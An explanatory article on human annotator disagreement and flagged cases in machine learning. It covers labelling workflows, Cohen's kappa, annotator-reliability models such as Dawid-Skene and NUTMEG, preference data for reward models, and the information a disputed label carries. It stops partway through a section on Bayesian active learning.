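# Learning from annotator disagreement and flagged cases in human-in-the-loop machine learning

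## Labels, disagreements and flags in human-supervised machine learning

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that come with the right answer. For many tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic or which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, only people can supply that answer. Researchers and companies therefore pay annotators to attach answers, called labels, to items one at a time. The wider arrangement is called human-in-the-loop machine learning because people continue to check and correct the model after its release. Annotators often disagree, and people who use the finished system sometimes object to what it did. A growing body of research holds that models learn more from these cases than from those on which everyone agrees. Whether they do depends a good deal on how human judgements are processed and used in training.

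### How a judgement becomes training data

A labelling project starts with a list of categories and a set of guidelines that explain when each one applies. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends that the organisers first test both on a small pilot batch, ideally one full of corner cases. They then revise the wording, send out the bulk of the items in batches, and check the quality of each batch as it comes back. Ideally at least two people label every item, but many projects don't do this. According to *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), often more than 90% of items are seen by only one annotator, so no disagreement can show up on them.

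Most training methods need one label per item, even when annotators have given several. The organisers can ask an expert to decide (adjudication), take the majority label, or run a statistical model that gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable. Klie and colleagues checked which method dataset papers report. Among the papers to which the question applied, 34% used majority voting, 14% had skilled people decide, 1% used a statistical model, and 46% didn't report a method. The practice of reducing several labels to one has persisted through a decade of criticism. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) still describes standard practice in language research as treating disagreement as a problem to eliminate, and Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, call the result a "consensus trap".

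Training then adjusts the model so that its output for each item moves closer to the stored label. A toxicity filter outputs the probability that an item is toxic, such as 0.93. A website using the filter sets a threshold, hides items that score well above it, and may send items that score near it to human moderators. Readers can report toxic items that the filter missed. If the site adds the corrected labels to the next round of training data, the corrections feed back into the model.

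Chatbots learn from a different sort of label, the preference pair, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two model answers and picks the better one. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. They usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 at 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)), where s₁ and s₂ are the answers' scores, so equal scores give 50% and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that some early projects let annotators mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred an answer, but kept only the winner and loser for training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such data as ground truth, since two reasonable annotators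 may disagree and either may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

Models now do some of the labelling. According to Lambert, academic comparisons find AI-made preference data about as good as human data, though the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Models also disagree with one another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had several language models judge the same safety dataset, and every pair gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the samples.

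### Three comments

Suppose a news site asks five annotators to mark each reader comment as toxic or not toxic. The comments here are invented.

- Comment A: "You're a worthless idiot and nobody here wants you around." All five call it toxic.
- Comment B, under an article about the mayor: "What is it with these clowns at city hall?" Two call it toxic and three don't, so the majority label is "not toxic".
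- Comment C: "Lots of pigeons moving into our building lately." All five call it not toxic. A month later a reader reports it. On a forum this reader knows, "pigeons" is a slur for an immigrant group.

Real datasets contain many comments like A and B. For *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues collected 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter, and had five American crowdworkers judge whether each one was offensive. To keep out careless work, they hid a tweet on which three linguists had agreed in every group of five, and discarded the whole group if the worker got that tweet wrong. The workers were unanimous on about 42% of the tweets, split 4–1 on 29% and split 3–2 on 28%. Rhetorical questions like comment B were very common among the 3–2 splits. These shares are a poor guide to Twitter at large, because the team deliberately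 picked many tweets on which a set of automatic classifiers disagreed. The classifiers were unanimous on about 92% of the unfiltered pool.

Other research describes cases like comment C. *IYKYK* (2025), on the coded language of extremist groups, describes an earlier glossary of 300 antisemitic "dogwhistles", expressions with a covert meaning for those in the know. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) presents a collection of posts that a reader unfamiliar with the discourse would not flag on first pass, but that someone with experience of the targeted group would plausibly read differently. The researchers chose the posts for that property, so the collection shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. *ModelCitizens* (2025), which compares annotators from inside and outside a targeted group, calls what happened with comment C "missed harm". But outsiders do not always err towards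 leniency. They rated content about Asians as less toxic than insiders did, but content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic.

A flag differs from a disagreement. Comment C has five identical labels, so a search for disputed items would miss it. A sixth person, whom nobody had asked, objected to the labels and gave a reason. If the five annotators heard that reason, they would probably all change their answer. That makes their labels annotation errors in the strict sense, labels that annotators would withdraw on a second look, even though they are unanimous. The annotators of comment B might look again and change nothing. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, coined the term human label variation for differences of that kind, where each label is defensible.

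### Disputed, flagged, uncertain, hard

In papers, "difficult", "ambiguous" or "informative" data can mean items that people gave different labels, that someone singled out, that the model is unsure of, or that people find hard to judge. These properties often occur together, but each can occur alone.

| Item | Disputed | Flagged | Model unsure | Hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment B, with a confident model | yes | no | no | no |
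| Comment C | no | yes | no | no |
| "ur a w4ste of 0xygen" | no | no | yes | no |
| "Not after what the second one did, though." | no | no | no | yes |

All five annotators of comment B may have answered within two seconds, each quite sure. A model trained on thousands of jibes at politicians may give it a toxicity score of 0.04. The misspelt insult is the reverse case. Any person understands it at a glance, but a model that has never seen the spelling gives it 0.5. The last item is a reply to a deleted post, and nobody can tell what it means. The form has no "unclear" option and the guidelines say to choose "not toxic" when in doubt, so all five annotators do, slowly and without conviction. The model has seen many such fragments with that label and predicts it confidently. Only the annotators' response times, or a question about how sure they were, would show that the item was difficult.

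Leonardelli and colleagues measured how closely disagreement among people matches disagreement among classifiers. They trained five classifiers on slightly different versions of an older abuse dataset, so that every tweet had five human votes and five machine votes. The correlation between human and machine agreement was a moderate 0.51. Of the 3,062 tweets that split people 3–2, the classifiers were unanimous on 857, or 28%. Of the 4,535 on which people were unanimous, the classifiers split 3–2 on 1,176, or 26%. The selection of tweets affects both percentages, and a split among five classifiers is only a proxy for one model's uncertainty. Even so, anyone who used the tweets that split the classifiers in place of those that split people, or the reverse, would have picked many of the wrong tweets.

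This confusion appears in the literature. Plank cites studies of "data maps", which sort training items by how a model behaves on them during training, and in which "ambiguous" items help the model to generalise. Plank counts this as further evidence that human uncertainty in labelling is beneficial. But a data map records the model's difficulty with an item, and people may have labelled the same item without hesitation. The result therefore supports the case for disputed items only to the extent that the ambiguous items are also the ones annotators disagree on.

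### Why agreement came to mean quality

Two annotators who label at random will still agree some of the time, and if nearly everything belongs to one category they will agree nearly all of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and E the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values mean that the two agree less than chance would have them do. Take 100 comments and two annotators who each call 20 of them toxic:

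| | Second annotator: toxic | Second annotator: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: toxic | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| First annotator: not toxic | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 12 + 72 = 84 comments, so A = 0.84. If each had assigned 20 "toxic" labels at random, both would have chosen "toxic" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of comments and "not toxic" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so E = 0.68. Kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50. If they had still agreed on 84 comments but each had labeled half of all the comments toxic, E would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.68. Cohen's kappa handles only two annotators. For five, as with the comments above, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. James (2026) adds in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, that kappa is unstable when the categories are very unequal in size, as they usually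 are in toxicity data.

Kappa caught on in language research through *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 2008), first published in 1996. Researchers at the time often labelled a text themselves and showed a few persuasive examples. Carletta argued that a result can't be reproduced if different people can't agree on the judgements behind it. Raw percentages didn't help, because two annotators who each put 95% of items in one category would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. Carletta borrowed kappa from content analysis, along with the rule of thumb that values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. By that rule, the annotators in the table fail, while the pair with the even split barely pass with the same raw agreement.

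This was a sensible reform, but people later read too much into the number. Klie and colleagues call the usual cut-offs arbitrary and without theoretical foundation. They and James stress that agreement shows a procedure is reliable, meaning that it gives the same answer when repeated, but doesn't show that the answer is right. Comment C has perfect agreement, for example, but its label could still be wrong.

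Organisers can also artificially produce a high agreement score. Aroyo and Welty describe guidelines for marking relations in news text that defined geographic relations as static. Annotators therefore had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in "the nation's capital" in a sentence about her having left to get away from it. In Aroyo and Welty's experience, making such guidelines more and more precise removes disagreement but doesn't improve the labels.

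### The claim and what it needs

Aroyo and Welty coined the opposing view's slogan, that disagreement is "not noise but signal". Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works, describe the field as moving toward this view. The slogan covers several different proposals, though. Plank hypothesises that a model could learn from fewer items if each came with its full spread of labels. Leonardelli and colleagues want more ambiguous items, above all in test sets. Their proposal is about evaluating models, and it could be right even if models learned nothing from such items.

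The claim is that, for the same spending on human work, an item that annotators disagree on or someone flags improves a model's later judgements more than an item that everyone labels alike and nobody questions. Four things must be true for a disputed item such as comment B to support this claim.

1. The disagreement is not mere error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for variation that obscures an item's true label, such as lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and "signal" for differences that stem from the annotators' own beliefs and experience. If the two "toxic" votes on comment B were slips of the mouse, the split is a fact about mice. Aroyo and Welty themselves accept that disagreement sometimes means a worker is doing a bad job.

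2. The disagreement bears on what the model should learn. Aroyo and Welty's annotators split over whether a sentence about a contrast agent and a disease expressed "cause" or "side effect". Both readings were reasonable. But for a system that only has to find reports of drugs harming patients, the split is beside the point.

3. The model doesn't predict it already. If the filter gives comments like B a 40% chance of being toxic, another 3–2 split adds little. This depends on the model as much as on the item, so the same comment can be worth labelling in one year and redundant the next. It also means that an agreed item can be the more instructive of the two, as the misspelt insult would be.

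4. The training method can use it. Once the site stores only the majority label, comment B looks exactly like a comment that all five annotators passed as harmless. A reward model has the same difficulty. If three people in five prefer one answer, the Bradley–Terry formula calls for a lead of about 0.4 points, but training on the bare winner keeps pushing the lead wider. Methods that keep the spread of labels do exist. In a comparison across many datasets, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, in *Learning from Disagreement*, found that which method came out ahead depended heavily on the dataset and on how they scored the models.

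The same conditions apply to a flag, with the reader's objection in place of the annotators' split. The reader who reported comment C could be mistaken, or could be pointing out something the site's filter already handles. Flags also need a further premise.

5. The way people select cases does not mislead. An organiser decides which items annotators see, whereas a flag depends on who happened to be reading and what bothered them enough to report it. Readers report "pigeons" when it is a slur. Nobody reports the comments that really are about birds, and a model that meets the word only in flagged comments will learn that pigeons are toxic.

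## Why annotators disagree, and how to tell error from real difference

Disputed items can teach a model something only if the differences between annotators are more than mistakes. Some are mistakes, and a 3–2 split looks the same whether it comes from error or from a real difference in judgment. Much of the research on telling these apart uses natural language inference, a task in which an annotator reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: entailment (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradiction (if the premise is true, the hypothesis is false) or neutral (the premise doesn't settle it). The task seems closer to logic than to opinion, so persistent disagreement on it is hard to attribute to taste.

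### Five causes of disagreement

A slip is a label that doesn't reflect what the annotator thinks of the item, such as a wrong click or a misread sentence. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) records a clear case. The premise was that some people had made little effort to convert the locals, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. One annotator marked it as entailing that the Jesuits had helped to convert them. The annotator explained that "the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with either text, and later rejected the label.

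Other items are ambiguous, so even careful readers can interpret them differently. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses a speaker who complains that a venue isn't large enough and that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". Asked whether it follows that the venue doesn't hold many people, three of five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. They may have disagreed because forty thousand is a lot of people, but perhaps not for a stadium.

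Unclear rules or missing categories can split annotators who understand an item the same way. In some of the pairs that Jiang and de Marneffe examined, both the premise and the hypothesis are questions, as in "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?" A question is neither true nor false, but annotators could choose only from the usual three labels. Of the 100 who labeled this pair, 59 chose neutral, 40 contradiction and one entailment. A guideline about questions, or a fourth category, would probably have removed most of that split.

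Annotators also differ in values and experience. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of eight countries in which people disagreed strongly about how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in every country rated support for mass murder as very harmful. Patton and colleagues (2019), cited by Xu and Jurgens, found that members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators.

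Finally, an annotator may have no opinion and answer only because the form requires an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a person who had rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In that exchange, the user wrote "Hello", and the chatbot returned the greeting and offered help.

These causes overlap, and even specialists can't always identify them. Jiang and de Marneffe sorted inference pairs into ten finer categories, often giving one pair several. Two annotators with graduate training in linguistics reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 on the categories, which is decent but means they still disagreed about the cause in quite a few cases. Ambiguous items don't always produce disagreement. For example, 82 of 100 annotators accepted that if technological advances come in waves, advances in electronics do too, although not all technology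 is electronic.

### Enforcing one rule or recording beliefs

Whether an unusual label is an error depends on what the dataset is for. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two purposes. In a prescriptive dataset, annotators are supposed to set their own opinions aside and apply one rule written in the guidelines. A platform that wants a filter to enforce its content policy needs this kind. A descriptive dataset records what annotators themselves believe, as a survey does, and suits a researcher who wants to know how different people see hate speech.

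In a prescriptive dataset, disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. In a descriptive dataset, it may be what the researcher wanted to find. For example, two of five annotators called comment B, the jibe about "clowns at city hall", toxic. If the site's policy allows insults aimed at officials, those two votes are errors, and the annotators would presumably withdraw them if shown the policy. But the votes are data rather than errors if the site wants to know how its readers would take the comment.

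Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets to label as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
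| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, while asking about "criteria" without them had no effect. Annotators who had only the short definition disagreed on much the same posts as those who gave their personal view, so they had probably fallen back on their own opinions. The detailed guidelines stopped annotators from recording their own beliefs about hate speech, but did not necessarily change those beliefs.

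This causes a problem for anyone reusing old data. According to Röttger and colleagues, most dataset creators in language research have never chosen between the two purposes. They gave annotators a loose definition, as in the third group, but stored a single label as though there had been a rule. Without a rule, nobody can tell afterwards whether a minority vote on comment B was an error.

Both kinds of dataset are hard to build well. Guidelines for a prescriptive dataset never cover every case, even when they run to 300 pages, as did the Facebook moderation rules that a whistleblower shared in 2021. A descriptive dataset needs enough annotators to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that collected toxicity judgements from 641 people but could afford to do so for only 15 items.

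### Does the disagreement go away with more labels?

If annotators disagreed only because of random mistakes, collecting more labels would solve the problem, because the mistakes would average out. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on 500 inference pairs from five datasets. They showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers, who rated it on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". They then removed 14 workers whose ratings didn't track other people's, along with workers and pairs that had too few usable ratings, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's ratings so that a habit of using only the middle of the slider wouldn't count as disagreement.

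For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two curves to the rest. One was a single bell curve, the shape to expect if there is a right answer and people miss it by varying amounts. The other could have several peaks. They then checked which curve better predicted the ratings they had set aside. For most pairs, the two did about equally well, but where they differed, the curve with several peaks almost always did better. On those pairs, the ratings cluster around different values, and their average can fall between the clusters, where there are few ratings. The disagreement also persisted when they varied how much context the workers saw.

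This is good evidence that slips don't explain those pairs, since random slips wouldn't put a second peak in the same place for new people. It is weaker evidence that both groups are right. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept the instructions light to learn what people infer on their own, so the two groups could simply have interpreted a loosely defined task differently. A single peak was enough for most pairs, so the result doesn't support treating every split as meaningful.

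Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) ran a smaller check on *WANLI*, a dataset of inference pairs that a language model wrote and crowdworkers labelled, with two workers labelling each pair. To decide whether to pay for a third label where the workers disagreed, the team drew 80 disputed pairs at random, and two of the paper's authors labelled each one separately. If the workers had simply been careless, the authors should have mostly agreed with each other. They agreed on 49%, about the rate expected if each had chosen at random between the two disputed labels. In 12% of cases, all three possible labels appeared among the four annotations. The team concluded that a third label would seldom "correct" anything and decided not to collect one.

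With only 80 pairs, the 49% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The pairs were also unusually hard, because the team had told the language model to imitate examples on which an earlier classifier's predictions wavered, and had then kept the new pairs on which they wavered most. The result therefore doesn't show how often disputes are genuine in general. It does show that the people who designed a task, and know its rules best, may be unable to settle its disputed items by looking again.

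### Weighting annotators by their reliability

Since rechecking labels is expensive, many projects try to separate good labels from bad ones statistically. The standard approach goes back to a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that every annotator has a characteristic error rate. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority labels, and calculates how often each annotator matches them. It then re-estimates the true labels, giving more weight to annotators who match more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Xu and Jurgens trace many later methods back to this one, and crowdsourcing platforms can use similar scores of how often annotators match the estimated labels to filter out spammers.

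A simplified version, with one accuracy for each annotator, shows how the weighting works. Suppose two annotators, each with an accuracy of 0.9, call a comment toxic, and three others, each with an accuracy of 0.6, call it not toxic. The model starts with equal probabilities for toxic and not toxic.

- If the comment is toxic, the first two are right and the other three are wrong. The probability of these votes is 0.9² × 0.4³ = 0.05184.
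- If it isn't toxic, the first two are wrong and the other three are right. The probability is 0.1² × 0.6³ = 0.00216.

Dividing the first number by the second gives odds of 24 to 1 that the comment is toxic, a probability of 96%, although the majority label is "not toxic". Each vote from an annotator of accuracy *a* multiplies the odds of the label they chose by *a* / (1 − *a*). This factor is 9 for each of the two reliable annotators and only 1.5 for each of the other three. If the three really are careless, weighting votes this way is clearly better than taking the majority label.

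Now suppose the three are careful but belong to a group that reads 40% of the items differently from everyone else and labels the other 60% the same way. Most annotators come from outside the group, so the "true" labels that the computer infers are the outsiders' labels, and the three get an accuracy of 0.6. The numbers in the calculation are the same as before, so the three again lose by 24 to 1, even though they outnumber the other two on this comment.

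The group's agreement doesn't help its members, because the model assumes that annotators make errors independently and so treats their shared reading as three separate mistakes that happened to coincide. If the group differed from the outsiders on 60% of the items, its members' estimated accuracy would be 0.4. The model would then count each "not toxic" vote as evidence that the comment *is* toxic, and the odds that it is toxic would rise to about 273 to 1.

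A low reliability score can reflect carelessness or a consistent difference in judgement. The model can't separate the two because it assumes that each item has one true label, which rules out the second explanation. A project that uses these scores to clean its data therefore removes informative votes along with careless ones.

### One label for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changed that assumption. Its model gives each item one true label per group of annotators, where a group might be women, or people over 60. Each annotator has some probability of paying attention on any given item. Attentive annotators give their group's label. Inattentive ones answer by personal habit, such as always clicking "not toxic", and may be right by luck. The model estimates the group labels and the annotators' attentiveness together, so someone who often disagrees with the majority but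 agrees with their own group can get a good score.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. Then they varied how many items divided the groups and how often annotators answered at random. As the share of divisive items rose, older methods, including majority voting and Dawid and Skene's model, stayed accurate for the majority but got worse at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its estimates of each annotator's carefulness correlated with the truth at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used older method.

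The simulation favors the model, since Ivey and colleagues generated the data by much the same rules that the model assumes. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's labels when the minority made up 30% of the annotators, but more than 15 were necessary when it made up 10%. At 10%, choosing five annotators at random for each item leaves about 59% of the items with no label from the minority, and no statistical method can make up for the missing labels.

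Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings that recorded annotators' gender, age, race and education. They trained classifiers on labels from NUTMEG, labels from the older methods, and individual annotators' uncleaned labels, then measured how well each classifier predicted the labels of new people in each group. The NUTMEG labels worked best for politeness, but there was no significant difference between the methods for offensiveness. When the researchers read the offensiveness data, they found plenty of disagreement, but it didn't divide by demographic group. For example, some people are offended by an encouraging remark with a swear word in it and others aren't, whatever their age or gender.

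As that second result suggests, NUTMEG protects a minority only if someone has recorded the characteristic that defines it or can infer the group from how people label. NUTMEG also assumes one right answer within each group, so a woman who disagrees with most other women in the dataset looks inattentive, just as the three annotators above looked inaccurate. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic characteristics don't consistently explain how people label less socially charged tasks, such as natural language inference. For those tasks, sorting annotators by age or gender may add little.

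### Asking annotators for their reasons

Another approach is to ask the annotators themselves. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four people label 500 inference pairs and write a one-sentence reason for every label. Annotators could give a pair more than one label, and they produced 1,933 labels in total. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and reasons for each pair, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A pair could keep several labels after this check, whereas expert adjudicators in other projects have to settle on one.

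A label on a pair counted as an error only if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it on the second look. This check reduced the number of distinct labels on the 500 pairs from 878 to 749, or from 1.76 to 1.50 per pair. The annotators took back only about 15% of the labels, so most of the variation remained. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Under a different rule, which kept the labels whose reasons at least two of the other three annotators accepted, 642 labels remained and alpha was 0.69.

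In these figures, errors accounted for a meaningful part of the disagreement, but not most of it. The share may differ on other pairs, because the researchers took these from a collection where earlier annotators had already disagreed. Removing the errors raised agreement without anyone imposing a single answer.

This method may count some changes of mind as errors, because annotators saw their colleagues' reasons before judging their own. One pair matched a statement that newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" with the hypothesis that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction, then rejected that label on the second look, although two colleagues found the reason acceptable. By the strict definition this is an error, but someone who had not seen the others' arguments might have kept the label. The method can also miss errors, since an annotator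 can confidently repeat a misreading.

Having annotators judge items twice is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, so each pair took around 20 minutes of human work. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the errors. Standard error-detection methods did much worse than people, and GPT-4, the best automatic system they tried, also did worse. That comparison dates from early 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reuses the data in a statistical framework that can estimate how difficult an item is separately from how each annotator tends to answer, because the same people judged the same items twice.

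### The objection that there is no preference to record

All of these methods assume that an attentive annotator has a view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often false, especially for the value-laden judgements used to train chatbots. Training on preference data assumes that each person has a preference between answers, that the labelling task captures it, and that combining many people's labels recovers the truth when they disagree. Critics of majority labels dispute the last assumption, saying that disagreement may reflect different values. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the first two. If a person had no preference, treating their vote as evidence of diverse opinion is as much a mistake as outvoting it.

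Sixty years of research on surveys and decisions helps explain why annotators disagree. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, more people choose a treatment described as having "90% survival" than one described as having "10% mortality", although the two mean the same thing.

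Ghafouri and colleagues derive four types of response from this. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person rated the same exchange twice.

| Response type | Exchange | Ratings | What to do with such responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no view to report | The chatbot politely acknowledges a thank-you | 100, 50 | Exclude or give less weight |
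| Constructed preference: a view formed on the spot | The chatbot declines to judge whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the task went wrong | The chatbot repeats the user's question word for word | 47, 1 | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, here an unsettled one | The chatbot agrees that a leader of an insurrection can't be a good person | 63, 85 | Use for training |

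To sort responses into types such as non-attitudes and constructed preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a person answers consistently when nothing relevant has changed. One check repeats an item later, and low consistency suggests a non-attitude. Another rewords the item without changing its meaning, and a person whose answer changes with the wording has probably constructed a preference. Reversing the order of two answers shows whether someone favours whichever comes first. Comparing different items about the same value shows whether someone holds a coherent position. On a 100-point scale, they treat answers that differ by up to 15 points as consistent.

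None of these checks can detect annotators who each interpret the question consistently but differently from one another. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their disagreement will look like a difference in values, although it comes from an unclear rule.

#### What the data show

In PRISM, the team found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and 2%, a single case, as a genuine but unsettled preference. These percentages cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification also relied partly on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They decided that nobody could have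 one about a greeting, and classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. But a person might dislike a cheerful greeting on a bad day, or rate it lower after seeing a better one.

The rewording test is more convincing. PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be, includes three pairs of requests judged equivalent in meaning. The same person's two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. Large differences were more common for the reactor pair (24%) than for a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). Most ratings were therefore stable, but the unstable ones were concentrated where a safety team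 would most want to rely on them. However, three pairs are very few, and only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If that is right, inconsistent annotators make the combined label more lenient, rather than adding random noise that cancels out. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to be more lenient too.

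That result depends on how they measured inconsistency. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than using repeated or reworded items. They calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of the same person's ratings, counting a high ratio as inconsistent. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. For example, five privacy requests might range from a chief executive's degree to a stranger's home address. Someone who rates them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 will tend to have a higher ratio than someone who gives all five a 90, even though the first person may be paying closer attention.

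The flips are also less one-sided than the headline figure suggests. The simulation behind it repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority view. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the labels on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped them on 11. Some flipping therefore results from any change to the pool of annotators. The less consistent half was also more lenient, so removing it could silence a group with a different standard, much as Dawid and Skene's model does. That group would not be an obvious demographic one, because demographic and psychological characteristics barely predicted who was inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

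#### Does inconsistency prove that someone has no view?

Annotators who answer the same question differently on different occasions may still have a view, because people with a weak preference contradict themselves too. Someone who leans towards answer A might choose it three times out of four. If they answer twice independently, their two answers will differ 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable. Xu and Jurgens cite Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the labels were binary and all the items equally difficult, annotators who gave their usual answer 85% of the time would produce about that rate. Most people would say that such annotators have a view.

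Some inconsistency comes from the rating scale. The person who gave 87 and then 54 to the answer about Kanye West rated it above the midpoint both times, so a "good or bad" label wouldn't have changed. People can also get tired or learn something between two ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what annotators think, and that a missing attitude and a very unstable one can produce the same ratings. An annotator can also be consistent without having an opinion about the content, for example by always picking the longer answer.

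The objection still weakens the case for disputed items. With a single round of labels, which is all most datasets have, researchers can't tell whether annotators held firm opposing views or answered almost at random. When Leonardelli and colleagues' crowdworkers split 3–2 on a tweet, for instance, researchers can't tell from the votes how many of the five would have voted the same way a week later.

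Finding out why annotators disagree need not cost much. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a project spends $5,000 on 10,000 labels at 50 cents each. Showing annotators 5% of their items a second time adds 500 labels and $250. The repeated items would help identify people who answer at random and give a rough idea of how far to trust the disagreements. Telling whether someone has no view or one that changes with the wording also requires reworded items, and finding people who understand the question differently requires interviews or a statistical comparison between groups.

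## How much information a disputed label carries

If the five annotators of comment B, the jibe about "clowns at city hall", would all vote the same way again next week, their 3–2 split reflects real differences in judgement. A filter might still learn little from the split, because it may already predict it or not need it for its task. Information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits, helps to estimate how much a filter can learn from such a label.

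### Entropy and the spread of votes

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a share p of readers would call a comment toxic, the entropy of one randomly chosen reader's answer is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

When five annotators vote on a yes-or-no label, the entropy of their votes is 0 bits for a 5–0 split, 0.72 bits for 4–1 and 0.97 bits for 3–2. The maximum is 1 bit, the entropy of a fair coin flip.

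Entropy measures only how hard the next vote is to guess. By this measure, every disputed item carries more information than an undisputed one, which may be what people mean when they say that disputed items carry more information. But watching a thousand flips of a coin known to be fair doesn't make the next flip any easier to guess, although each flip has a full bit of entropy.

Five votes also give only a rough estimate of entropy. If 20% of all readers would call a comment toxic, then about a third of the time five randomly chosen annotators will all say it isn't, and the comment will appear to have zero entropy.

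### How far a label changes the predictions

A better measure is how much the learner expects a label to change what it believes. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, treat the learner as a collection of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is one setting of the model's parameters that is still plausible given the data so far, and each gives its own probability that a comment is toxic. The expected information gain from one label is then

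gain = h(average of the predictions) − average of h(each prediction).

The first term is the learner's overall uncertainty about the label. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew which hypothesis was right. Houlsby and colleagues named the method BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, where "disagreement" means disagreement between hypotheses, not people.

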